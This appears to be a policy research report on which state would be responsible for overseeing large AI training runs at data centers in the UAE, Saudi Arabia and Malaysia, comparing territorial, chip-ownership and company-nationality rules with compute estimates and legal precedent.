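The Stargate UAE partners said in May 2025 that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it (*Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE*, 2025, on the UAE president's official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae). G42 also said it would pay for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*.

Greg Jasmin, Khazna's chief commercial officer, gave Khaleej Times a slightly different account, saying that Khazna's own team runs its data centers and that this is not a job for anyone else. Both accounts can be true if Khazna runs the buildings, including their power and cooling, while Oracle and OpenAI run the servers inside them. The cluster would then have operators from two states. Khazna could tell a government how much electricity a training run used, but the government would have to ask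 the American companies for the chip logs.

These statements don't establish who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user and "G42 (likely)" as the chip owner. It also notes that reported export agreements suggest G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips per year. Oracle usually owns the chips it operates, so it might own these too. Under a chip-ownership rule, the UAE would be responsible for a training run there if G42 owns the chips, and the United States if Oracle does.

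Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Under a territorial rule, the UAE would therefore have to supervise a site built by a company that one of its most senior officials controls.

### Whether the first 200 megawatts were running

The first 200 megawatts seem to have been nearly finished by December 2026, but there is no public confirmation that they were running.

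In February 2026, the contractor ALEC Holdings told the Dubai stock market that the structures were up and mechanical and electrical work was under way, Zawya reported. In May, the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first batch of advanced chips had reached the country and the 200 megawatts would start "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). He did not say which data center the chips were for. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, a promotional page, gave the third quarter as the target. In August, Jasmin said only that Khazna was on track to hand over capacity to customers that year. Customers may still need to install and test servers after a handover, so Khazna could meet that target before any chips were working.

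By October, the first 200 megawatts were "almost finished", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, but Zanon found it unclear how far the work had progressed. On 18 November, Epoch AI still listed the site's working capacity as zero and gave 1 December as the operational date for the two buildings.

That date is a projection. Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old and showed two partly constructed buildings. Epoch AI compared them with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, where construction was three to six months ahead but progressing more slowly. The Ajman building was due in December 2026 after a delay of more than a year, and Epoch AI concluded that the Abu Dhabi buildings would be ready at about the same time.

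OpenAI had a service running in data centers in the UAE by early November. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot in which officials use OpenAI's models to check applications against government rules, starting with food imports. The article doesn't identify the data centers, so it isn't evidence that Stargate UAE had opened.

Epoch AI's median estimate for completion of the rest of the gigawatt is January 2028. The credit rating agency S&P expects it within about three years, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026).

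### Microsoft's chips in the UAE

Microsoft had AI chips in the UAE before construction of Stargate began. In November 2025, it said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, under earlier US licenses. It had also received licenses to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft said it was using its chips there to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself.

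An A100 performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If Microsoft used that speed to calculate its A100 equivalents, all the chips together could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. Even if Microsoft put them all in one cluster and stopped serving customers, the total would be slightly below the 10^26 FLOP in the hypothetical commitment.

If Microsoft trained one of its own models on these chips, the United States would be the home state of both the developer and the chip owner. Only the territorial rule would make the UAE responsible.

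### Humain's projects in Saudi Arabia

Humain builds data centers, buys chips and sells cloud services, so it may be the landlord, the operator and the chip owner at the same site. The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51 percent of it. Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, acquired the other 49 percent on 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

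Humain's targets are far larger than the deliveries it has scheduled. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that the company wants 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. The first delivery under Humain's expanded agreement with Nvidia is 14 megawatts. S&P thinks Humain's projects could reach 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, less than the company's target, and expects most new Saudi capacity only late in the decade.

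That delivery consists of about 6,000 Nvidia B300 chips for Humain's own cloud service, starting in the last quarter of 2026. If they are about as fast as the B200, they could perform around 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Another 21,000 chips of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation are due from mid-2027. They depend on US export approvals (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

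Humain has set aside 50 of the 70 megawatts that the newer chips will use for an American customer that it has not named. A proportional share of the chips would be about 15,000. Even at the GB300's speed, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough for a training run above the threshold. A state that relied on public announcements would not know which company to ask about such a run.

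Humain will own at least some of its chips. Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to 1.1 billion riyals (about $293 million) to buy and install chips that draw about 25 megawatts, according to Arab News. If a foreign company trained a model on those chips, both the territorial rule and the chip-ownership rule would make Saudi Arabia responsible.

Humain's planned campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, divides the roles among more states. Humain is developing it with DataVolt, which will own and operate the site, and work has begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts starting in late 2027. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus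 at Neom* reports that Nebius expects to install Nvidia-based equipment and serve customers worldwide. If Nebius owns that equipment, a chip-ownership rule would make the Netherlands responsible for whatever those customers train in Saudi Arabia.

In November 2025, Humain announced the biggest American projects in Saudi Arabia: a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's company xAI, and a plan with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh. These figures are planned capacity, and the companies need US licenses before they can install advanced American chips. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that AWS also planned to launch a cloud project in the country in 2026, but that launch would not show that the Riyadh chips were in place.

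| Project | Chip owner | User | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | G42 or Oracle | OpenAI | Nearly finished; no confirmed start |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft and its cloud customers | Some chips in use by 2025, more licensed |
| Humain Cloud, 14 MW | Humain | Humain's cloud customers | Installation due to start in late 2026 |
| Humain's 50 MW block | Not public | Unnamed US company | Planned from mid-2027 |
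| Oxagon, 50 MW | Probably Nebius | Nebius's customers | Preliminary agreement; planned from late 2027 |
| Humain and xAI, 500 MW | Not public | xAI | Announced in 2025 |

### The US approvals and their conditions

The United States controls the supply of chips to these sites through export licenses and has used this power to obtain promises from the companies and the host governments.

Some of the terms for the UAE are public. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the campus's computing capacity is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The UAE promised strict measures to prevent diversion of the technology, and the two governments agreed to strengthen operators' checks on their customers. In return for the chips, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to a Reuters report in The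 Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* confirms the investment and mentions a broader Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes the 2025 agreement as allowing the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips each year. G42 would keep 20 percent for its own use, and American companies would get the rest. G42's 100,000 chips would match the number in the export agreements that Epoch AI mentions.

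In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced a smaller approval, which allowed G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s if they met strict security and reporting requirements. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold about 100,000 GB300s, so to fill the buildings, G42 would need further approvals or an American company such as Oracle would have to bring in chips under its own licenses.

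The full licenses are not public because US law generally keeps such information confidential. So outsiders can't check which security measures the companies must take, what they must report, how many chips have arrived under each license, or whether any condition distinguishes training from other uses. It is also unclear exactly which AI ties with China the UAE had to cut.

The published conditions cover the security of the chips and who may use them. None requires OpenAI, G42 or the UAE to report a planned training run or evaluate a model. A company could meet all the conditions and still train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP without telling any government. The conditions' reporting requirements could still be useful for a national commitment, because they may already give the United States a count of the chips at each site.

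### How large a run the first 200 megawatts could support

The partners have not said how many chips the first 200 megawatts will power. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) reports an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a GB300 system with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts can power about 1,400 systems, or roughly 100,000 chips.

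Nvidia's specifications give each chip a speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (The advertised peak is twice as high, but it assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in the calculation, which it usually can't do in training.) For a 90-day run at 40 percent utilization:

100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

This is nearly eight times the threshold, which the cluster would pass in less than 12 days. It is also about three times the capacity of the cluster that ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia. The total would be 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP at 30 percent utilization and 9.7 × 10^26 at 50 percent.

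The chip count is the weakest part of the calculation. TrendForce assigned all 200 megawatts to the servers. There would be fewer chips if that power also had to run the cooling, which uses a lot of electricity in Abu Dhabi's climate. Epoch AI treats the 200 megawatts as power for the computing equipment alone. Its estimate of 253,000 H100-equivalents gives almost exactly the same total speed as 100,000 GB300s.

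Far fewer chips would be enough. The 35,000 that the United States approved for G42 in November 2025 could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and about 13,000 of them could reach the threshold in that time. OpenAI could therefore use most of the first phase to serve customers and still do a training run that the hypothetical commitment would cover.

Epoch AI projects about 2 million H100-equivalents for the full gigawatt, because it expects the later buildings to get newer chips. At 40 percent utilization, that capacity would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a day and a half.

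### Will companies train frontier models there?

There is more evidence that companies will use the Gulf sites to serve users than that they will train frontier models there. In their joint statement, the partners promise "low latency inferencing", which means running finished models and returning answers quickly. The U.S. Department of Commerce emphasizes that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. Being close to users helps a chatbot reply quickly but hardly matters for training. OpenAI says the UAE will use its tools in government, energy, healthcare, education and transportation, and doesn't mention training in its announcement. The service that checks food import applications also runs finished models.

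The main evidence that the campus will be used for training is less direct. SemiAnalysis expects it to meet demand for both training and inference. OpenAI describes Stargate as a way to build "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world". A developer that is short of electricity at home also has a good reason to train wherever a gigawatt is available. But none of this shows that OpenAI has planned a particular training run in the UAE.

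The companies also have reasons to describe the sites as serving users. A host government wants its citizens and businesses to benefit, and American officials could find it harder to defend sending the most advanced training work abroad. OpenAI could later change how it uses the cluster without replacing the chips. Unless a confidential license or contract forbids the change, the only obstacles would be technical and commercial.

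Some work also falls between training and serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it based on the results. The attempts use the same kind of computation as answering a customer's question. OpenAI could generate them in Abu Dhabi at night, when fewer people in the region use its products, and update the model in the United States. A commitment would have to specify whether this computation counts toward the size of the training run.

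The evidence for Saudi Arabia is weaker because Humain and Nebius both sell capacity to other companies. The unnamed American customer could use its 50 megawatts for training or to run a large service for users, and Humain has not said which the customer intends.

### The attacks of 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS said drones had hit the two UAE sites directly, damaging the structures and interrupting power. Six months later, its cloud services in the region were still disrupted, according to The Straits Times. Khazna said all of its data centers had kept working.

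Iran also threatened Stargate UAE. In April, its armed forces released a video with what they said was a map of the site. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted.

In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four people said the 5 gigawatts would now probably be spread across the country instead of concentrated at one site. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. The first phase would continue at its current site, with better protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, but that the details were under continuous review.

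These attacks are strong evidence that a data center in the Gulf can be a military target, particularly when an American company uses it, but weaker evidence that developers will avoid training there. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so one that kept a recent copy elsewhere would lose time and equipment in an attack on the cluster, but not the model. It could then resume the run in another country, which would give the same run a second host state.

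Dispersing the campus across several sites would protect it, but Zanon notes that splitting the sites can hurt training. Each site could still be big enough for training by itself. Khazna told Khaleej Times that its future AI clusters could reach 250 megawatts, more than the first phase of Stargate UAE.

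## What would a territorial rule cover, and what would it miss?

Under a territorial rule, Malaysia would be responsible for ByteDance's training runs in Johor, and the UAE for OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi. The host is the only state that can inspect the data center without another government's consent. But Malaysia, the host with the best-documented controls, knows little about who uses the chips in its territory and even less about what those users train. A developer can also move the finished model to its home country and do its next training run in another country.

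### The case for making the host responsible

Large data centers are hard to hide. The operator has to arrange the land, the building and tens of megawatts of power long before a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP begins. Anyone with satellite images can watch the construction, as Epoch AI did in Abu Dhabi.

Malaysia's government already has a list of places to watch. By November 2026, it had approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* puts the country's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is enough for about 30 such runs at a time on H100s if the data centers did nothing else, and more on newer chips, which use less power for the same work.

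The host's officials can also enter a site, count the chips, demand the logs and, if the operator refuses, cut off the electricity. Because data centers need approval before they open, the host can attach conditions while the operator has a strong reason to accept them.

Finally, each site has only one host state. The building for ByteDance's planned cluster is in Malaysia, whichever company owns the chips. States also count greenhouse gas emissions by territory, which they can do without tracing who owns each factory.

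### What Malaysia's government can see and control

Malaysia's existing controls apply mainly when chips leave the country. Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips, and its regulations do not make data centers name their end users, as The Straits Times reports. Nvidia, an American company, requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers, so it may know more than the Malaysian government about who rents computing power in Johor.

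Malaysia's export controls on advanced AI chips date from 14 July 2025 and are based on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Act requires permits for listed items such as military equipment and nuclear materials. Section 12 extends it to unlisted items that may end up in a weapons program, and the controls apply that section to the chips. A company that knows or believes its chips may support such a program must notify the trade ministry at least 30 days before exporting them or moving them through Malaysia, and the ministry then decides whether to permit the shipment. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.8 million), according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025).

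The ministry described the measure more broadly, as a permit requirement for all exports of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reports that the requirement was meant to close gaps while the ministry considered adding the chips to the list of strategic items. But on Rahmat Lim & Partners' reading of the directive, an exporter with no reason to suspect a weapons use does not have to notify the government. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* also leaves open how closely the ministry would examine exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. The law firm adds that permit applicants must supply a re-export license from the chips' country of origin. Malaysia therefore relies partly on a US decision for American chips.

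Even if the directive had existed in March 2025, it would not have applied to the engineers on either reading, because the chips they used stayed in Malaysia.

Malaysian officials looked into that case after the press reported it. A similar question arose in November 2026 over Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said he could not see which law would justify an investigation if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He wanted to ensure that companies imported restricted chips for domestic use and did not re-export them. By that standard, training a Chinese company's model on a chip that stays in Johor raises no problem.

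A day later, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. It also said that officials' visits to the data centers where Speedmatrix was a tenant were part of regular monitoring and did not mean the company had been cleared. Malaysian officials can evidently enter the data centers. But the stated purpose of the checks was to find out whether the chips had moved, which an inspector can do by comparing serial numbers with import records. To find out what someone trained on the chips, an inspector would need the tenant's logs or cooperation.

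Malaysia can exclude a company quickly once that company has been identified. After the United States added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies to its Entity List of restricted foreign firms, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise every data center operator not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) describes this as advice, which is weaker than a legal ban. Malaysia also relied on the United States to identify the companies rather than finding them through its own inspections.

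### What the new disclosures would reveal

On 12 November 2026, Johari announced that Malaysia would legally require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and which large cloud companies are behind it. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data center bill before Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

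A chip count would show the government which sites could do a large training run. If an operator declared 36,000 B200s, the number Aolani planned to install, officials could ask that operator about its tenants and ignore sites with a few hundred chips.

They would also need to know the type of chip. At 40 percent utilization over 90 days, 20,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while 20,000 B200s perform about 1.4 × 10^26. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, according to a Tom's Hardware analysis that The Vanguard USA cites. The same analysis calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days draws about 45 megawatts on H100s but only about 25 megawatts, before cooling, on GB300s.

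The disclosures will cover only chips under US export controls. That makes sense for a government trying to satisfy Washington, but a commitment on training runs would have to cover every chip fast enough to be useful for large runs. A developer using chips outside those controls could carry out a large run without the cluster appearing in the disclosures.

The ministry is also collecting information on customers, but in late November 2026 it did not yet have details from operators about those based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that this was understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that co-location operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity. Even a full customer list could mislead officials if Chinese developers rented through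 local companies, as in the March 2025 case.

Together, these measures could give Malaysia the number of chips, the power they use and the name on the lease. From these, it could calculate the largest training run the tenant could do. But officials would have to ask the developer whether the tenant was training a model or serving users, and how capable the model might be. They would have to ask before training begins, because the hypothetical commitment calls for an evaluation by then and quarterly declarations could reach the ministry after a run had ended.

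### The promises in the US-Malaysia trade agreement

Malaysia came close to accepting much wider duties in October 2025, when it signed a trade agreement with the United States. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) would commit Malaysia to align with all US unilateral export controls in force, ensure that its companies do not undermine them, and cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List.

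These promises concern who receives technology and would not require Malaysia to find out what anyone trains. Another article could make finding out harder, because it forbids Malaysia to make American companies hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. A rule that every developer must submit its training plans before renting chips could conflict with that article if the developer were American, though not if it were Chinese. Regulators can still require source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or inspection. That exception doesn't mention training plans or a model's parameters, so a commitment on training runs would need its own clause to remove the doubt.

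The agreement has not taken effect, so Malaysia's export-control promises in it have no legal force. It was to enter into force 60 days after both governments confirmed that they had completed their legal procedures. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs at the center of the deal, and the next month Johari called the agreement "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). Neither side had sent a formal notice of termination by then, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026). In tariff talks that November, Malaysia still cited its early signature of the unratified agreement as a reason why its total US tariff should not exceed 19 percent, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* (2026).

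### Data embassies in the Gulf

A territorial rule assumes that the host's law applies inside the data center. Saudi Arabia has proposed an exception for data embassies, which are data centers that stand in one country but fall under the legal jurisdiction of another. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such arrangement in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. The draft defines a hub as a whole data center or a physically isolated, clearly marked section of one, as Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three types:

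- A private hub is one that a foreign government, called the guest country, operates alone.
- In an extended hub, an authorized company serves itself or others under the guest country's laws.
- A virtual hub has a local service provider but falls under foreign jurisdiction.

Saudi Arabia's draft law leaves the choice of supervising authority to the Council of Ministers. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the country has not enacted the draft, which would not regulate AI itself despite its title.

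If the proposed law passed, xAI's planned 500-megawatt data center could in principle become an extended hub with the United States as guest country. The site would remain on Saudi territory, so Saudi Arabia would answer for xAI's training runs under the territorial rule. But American law would govern access to the training data, the logs and the model, because all of them are data. Saudi officials might still be able to count the servers or cut off the power, depending on the terms, but they could have difficulty demanding the records they need to evaluate a run.

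States could deal with this by making the guest country answer for runs in its hubs, but that works only if the guest country has made the commitment. If it hasn't, a developer could escape the host's commitment through a change of legal status, without moving any servers. It would be safer for the host to keep responsibility and secure a right to reports and inspections in every hub agreement. Saudi Arabia might find that unattractive because, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, the draft is meant to attract foreign investment by assuring companies that their home country's law will apply.

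Virtual hubs would create a further difficulty, since one provider could have customers from many countries. Bird & Bird's *KSA* says hosted data would be subject to the laws of the "country of origin". For a Chinese developer that rents through a subsidiary in Singapore, the country of origin could be China or Singapore. Officials would then have to trace each customer's ownership, which the territorial rule was meant to avoid.

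The published terms for the Abu Dhabi campus do not place any part of the site under American law. On those terms, OpenAI's training there would remain subject to Emirati law.

### Hosts that have made no commitment

The territorial rule does not cover training in a host country that has made no commitment. Chinese companies alone have reportedly used or sought capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Japan. Closing the gap would require commitments from all five, and from any other country that later built a large data center.

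The best response is to make chip supplies depend on the host country's commitment. Few countries can produce advanced chips, and every large site needs tens of thousands of them. The states that control the supply could allow large shipments only to hosts that had promised to report and evaluate training runs, and could withhold the next shipment if a host broke its promise. They would need to keep a running count of the chips in each country, because many small orders can fill a large data center.

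The United States already distinguishes between host countries. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licenses to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American firms, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). The trade agreement with Malaysia would also have let Washington consider Malaysia's security cooperation when applying its export controls. Washington could use the same controls to impose a condition about training runs.

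But such a condition would have little immediate effect on chips already installed. At 40 percent utilization, the roughly 0.7 million H100-equivalents added in 2026 at sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants could perform about 20 runs of 10^26 FLOP every 90 days without new shipments. The effect on the host would grow later, as its chips fell behind newer ones. Chinese chips could also weaken the threat once China produces enough to export in large numbers. David Black of BlackBox Research told The Straits Times that a total ban on chip exports would push US partners toward Beijing. A condition that a host can meet without much difficulty is less likely to push it that way than a ban.

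### Hosts that lack expertise or prefer not to look

A state can make the commitment and do little to carry it out. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 percent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). In 2021, data centers accounted for 0.4 percent. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. A Malaysian official who demanded training plans from those customers would risk driving away a large part of a new industry.

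The conflict of interest is more direct in the Gulf, because a senior UAE official controls G42 and the Saudi state controls Humain. These governments could probably get any record the companies hold, but other states would have to decide whether to believe a government's reports about a company that it or one of its officials controls.

Lack of expertise is the easier problem to solve, because the host doesn't have to do all the work itself. It could require the developer to file a plan, have the operator confirm the number of chips and the dates, and invite specialists from other states to assess the model's likely capabilities. Suppose a developer declared a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP but had leased 36,000 B200s for 90 days. The lease would allow about five times that amount, and the host could ask what the remaining capacity was for. If the developer said it was serving users, inspectors would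 need its logs to check. To protect business secrets, the host could adopt the secure and confidential reporting system that Tan recommended for Malaysia.

Outside specialists can't do much if the host does not want to know. The best counterargument is that willful ignorance can cost the host investment. When the Megaspeed affair broke in November 2026, banking executives told The Straits Times that about half the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stopped, with delays of up to six months expected. Within weeks, Malaysia had announced the disclosure law and the advice to exclude the listed companies. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, saw a chance for the country to become a secure destination for AI investment by giving the ministry more powers.

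This episode is good evidence that a host responds to pressure, but the pressure came from the United States and concerned the diversion of chips to China. Malaysia responded by planning to count the same chips that US export controls cover. Other states would get a similar response only if they cared as much about unreported training runs and could detect them.

Even a host that investigates can lack information from abroad. Singapore examined Megaspeed and several other companies in 2025, and its authorities later said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. A commitment would therefore need to oblige other states to help the host, for example by sharing sales records or asking a developer's head office for documents.

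### When the model or the developer leaves

A host has its greatest power over a developer while the chips are running. When training ends, the developer can copy the model home and delete it from the servers. A finished model is much smaller than its training data, and a 300-gigabyte file takes less than seven hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Once the model is gone, the host can't test it again, supervise further training or prevent the developer from releasing it.

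This matters little for a commitment to report a training run and evaluate the plan beforehand, because the host has finished its task by the time the model leaves. It matters much more if states also want to evaluate the finished model. The host could then require the evaluation before the developer removes the model, much as Malaysia now controls the export of chips. But customs officers can find a server more easily than a file. Developers also save copies throughout training, and one could already be abroad before the evaluation begins. A host could make the operator restrict outgoing transfers, but that would make its data centers much less attractive. The host would need help from the state where the developer keeps the model to address anything that happens to it later.

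A developer can also avoid a strict host by doing its next training run elsewhere. Many Chinese customers have signed long leases, which makes moving harder, and a chip owner that wants to move its hardware out of Malaysia may need a Malaysian permit and a US re-export license. But a tenant can rent other chips instead, either from the region's spare capacity or in the United States and Europe, where some Chinese companies were already looking in November 2026.

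Only a limited number of places could host a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which needs about 14,300 B200s working together. If all the states with clusters of that size made the commitment, a developer would gain nothing by moving between them. Conditions on chip supply could then slow the growth of new sites elsewhere. How many developers would leave also depends on what the commitment requires. Filing a report takes little time, but waiting 90 days for an evaluation would double the time needed for a 90-day run. A host without a commitment could attract developers by letting them start at once.

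## What would a company-nationality rule cover, and what would it miss?

Under a company-nationality rule, China would answer for ByteDance's training runs in Johor, and the United States for OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi. The duty would follow a developer that moved its next run to another country. But a company's nationality can depend on which test states use, and the home state may know little about what its companies do in foreign data centers.

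### The case for making the home state responsible

The hypothetical commitment requires a state to evaluate the plan for a training run. The people who write that plan usually work at the developer's head office, and they choose the data, the size of the run and the safeguards. In the March 2025 case, Chinese officials could have questioned the engineers during their weeks of preparation in China, before the data reached Malaysia.

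The developer also keeps the finished model. Once the developer has copied the model to its home country, the host state can do little, but the home state can still order tests or restrict its release.

Under a company-nationality rule, a developer that rented data centers abroad would still be bound by its home state's rules. A single commitment by China would cover Chinese companies wherever they train, while a territorial rule would need a commitment from every country where they do so.

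A home state could also add up the compute used in a training run that is split across countries. Suppose Alibaba performed 6 × 10^25 FLOP of a run in China and the same amount in Malaysia. The portion in each country would be below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed it.

The developers known to train or seek capacity in Southeast Asia and the Gulf are nearly all Chinese or American, so under a company-nationality rule, commitments from China and the United States would cover most of this activity. If either country refused, much of it would be left uncovered. Without a Chinese commitment, for example, no state would be responsible for Chinese companies' training in Malaysia, even if Malaysia and all its neighbors had made commitments.

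### Place of incorporation, and the Barcelona Traction judgment

The four main tests of a company's nationality are its place of incorporation, the location of its headquarters, the nationality of its majority owners, and the nationality of whoever actually controls it. Incorporation is the easiest to check, because it is in a public register, but also the easiest to manipulate, because founders can register a company in a country where it does no business.

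The classic statement of the incorporation test comes from a dispute over the company Barcelona Traction. It was incorporated in Toronto in 1911 to develop an electricity network in Catalonia, and by 1936 its subsidiaries supplied most of the region's power, according to Refworld's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Belgium v. Spain); Second Phase*. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948. Belgium later sought compensation from Spain, arguing that Belgians owned 88 percent of the shares and that the Spanish authorities had unlawfully stripped the company of its property.

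The International Court of Justice (1970) held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim. The case concerned diplomatic protection, a state's right to seek redress when another state has wronged one of its nationals. The Court said that the traditional rule gives this right to the state under whose laws a company is incorporated and in whose territory it has its registered office, which in this case was Canada.

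The Court reasoned that a company has its own rights, separate from those of its shareholders. It also worried about letting the shareholders' states make claims, because someone with 1 percent of the shares would have as good a case for protection as someone with 90 percent, and because shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands. Similarly, if an AI developer's nationality depended on its shareholders, stock market trades could change it halfway through a training run.

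The judgment gives less support to a test based on registration alone than it first appears to. Barcelona Traction had kept its accounts and share registers in Canada for over 50 years and held board meetings there for many of those years, which the Court called "a close and permanent connection". The Court acknowledged that some states protect a company only if its management is in their territory or their nationals own a substantial part of it. It found that no single test of a genuine connection was generally accepted.

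The judgment also concerns a state's right to press a company's case, whereas a commitment on training runs would create a duty. Canada had stopped pressing the company's case, and the Court saw no legal vacuum in this because a state doesn't have to exercise a right. But a state that stopped supervising its developers' training runs would leave a gap in coverage. States could therefore accept the judgment and still choose a different test for their commitment.

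The Court also accepted that the law sometimes disregards a company's separate legal existence ("lifts the veil"), and it listed preventing the evasion of legal obligations as one purpose for doing so. A commitment could use the same exception against a company that exists only to hide the real developer.

Without such an exception, the incorporation test would give odd results for some of the largest Chinese developers. The top holding companies of ByteDance and Alibaba are registered in the Cayman Islands, a British territory. If those holding companies counted as the developers, the United Kingdom could be responsible for ByteDance's and Alibaba's training in Malaysia.

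### Ownership, and the US 50 percent rule

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, shows how an ownership test works. Before the rule, BIS did not automatically apply the Entity List's restrictions to a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries. The rule extends them to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies (Wiley Rein, *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls With New "50 Percent Rule"*, 2025). It has similar provisions for companies on the US list of military users and for some companies under US sanctions.

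The holdings of several listed companies count together. If one owns 30 percent of a company and another owns 25 percent, the total is 55 percent and the rule applies. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a cloud firm, the rule covers the cloud firm, although the listed company's economic share is only 36 percent.

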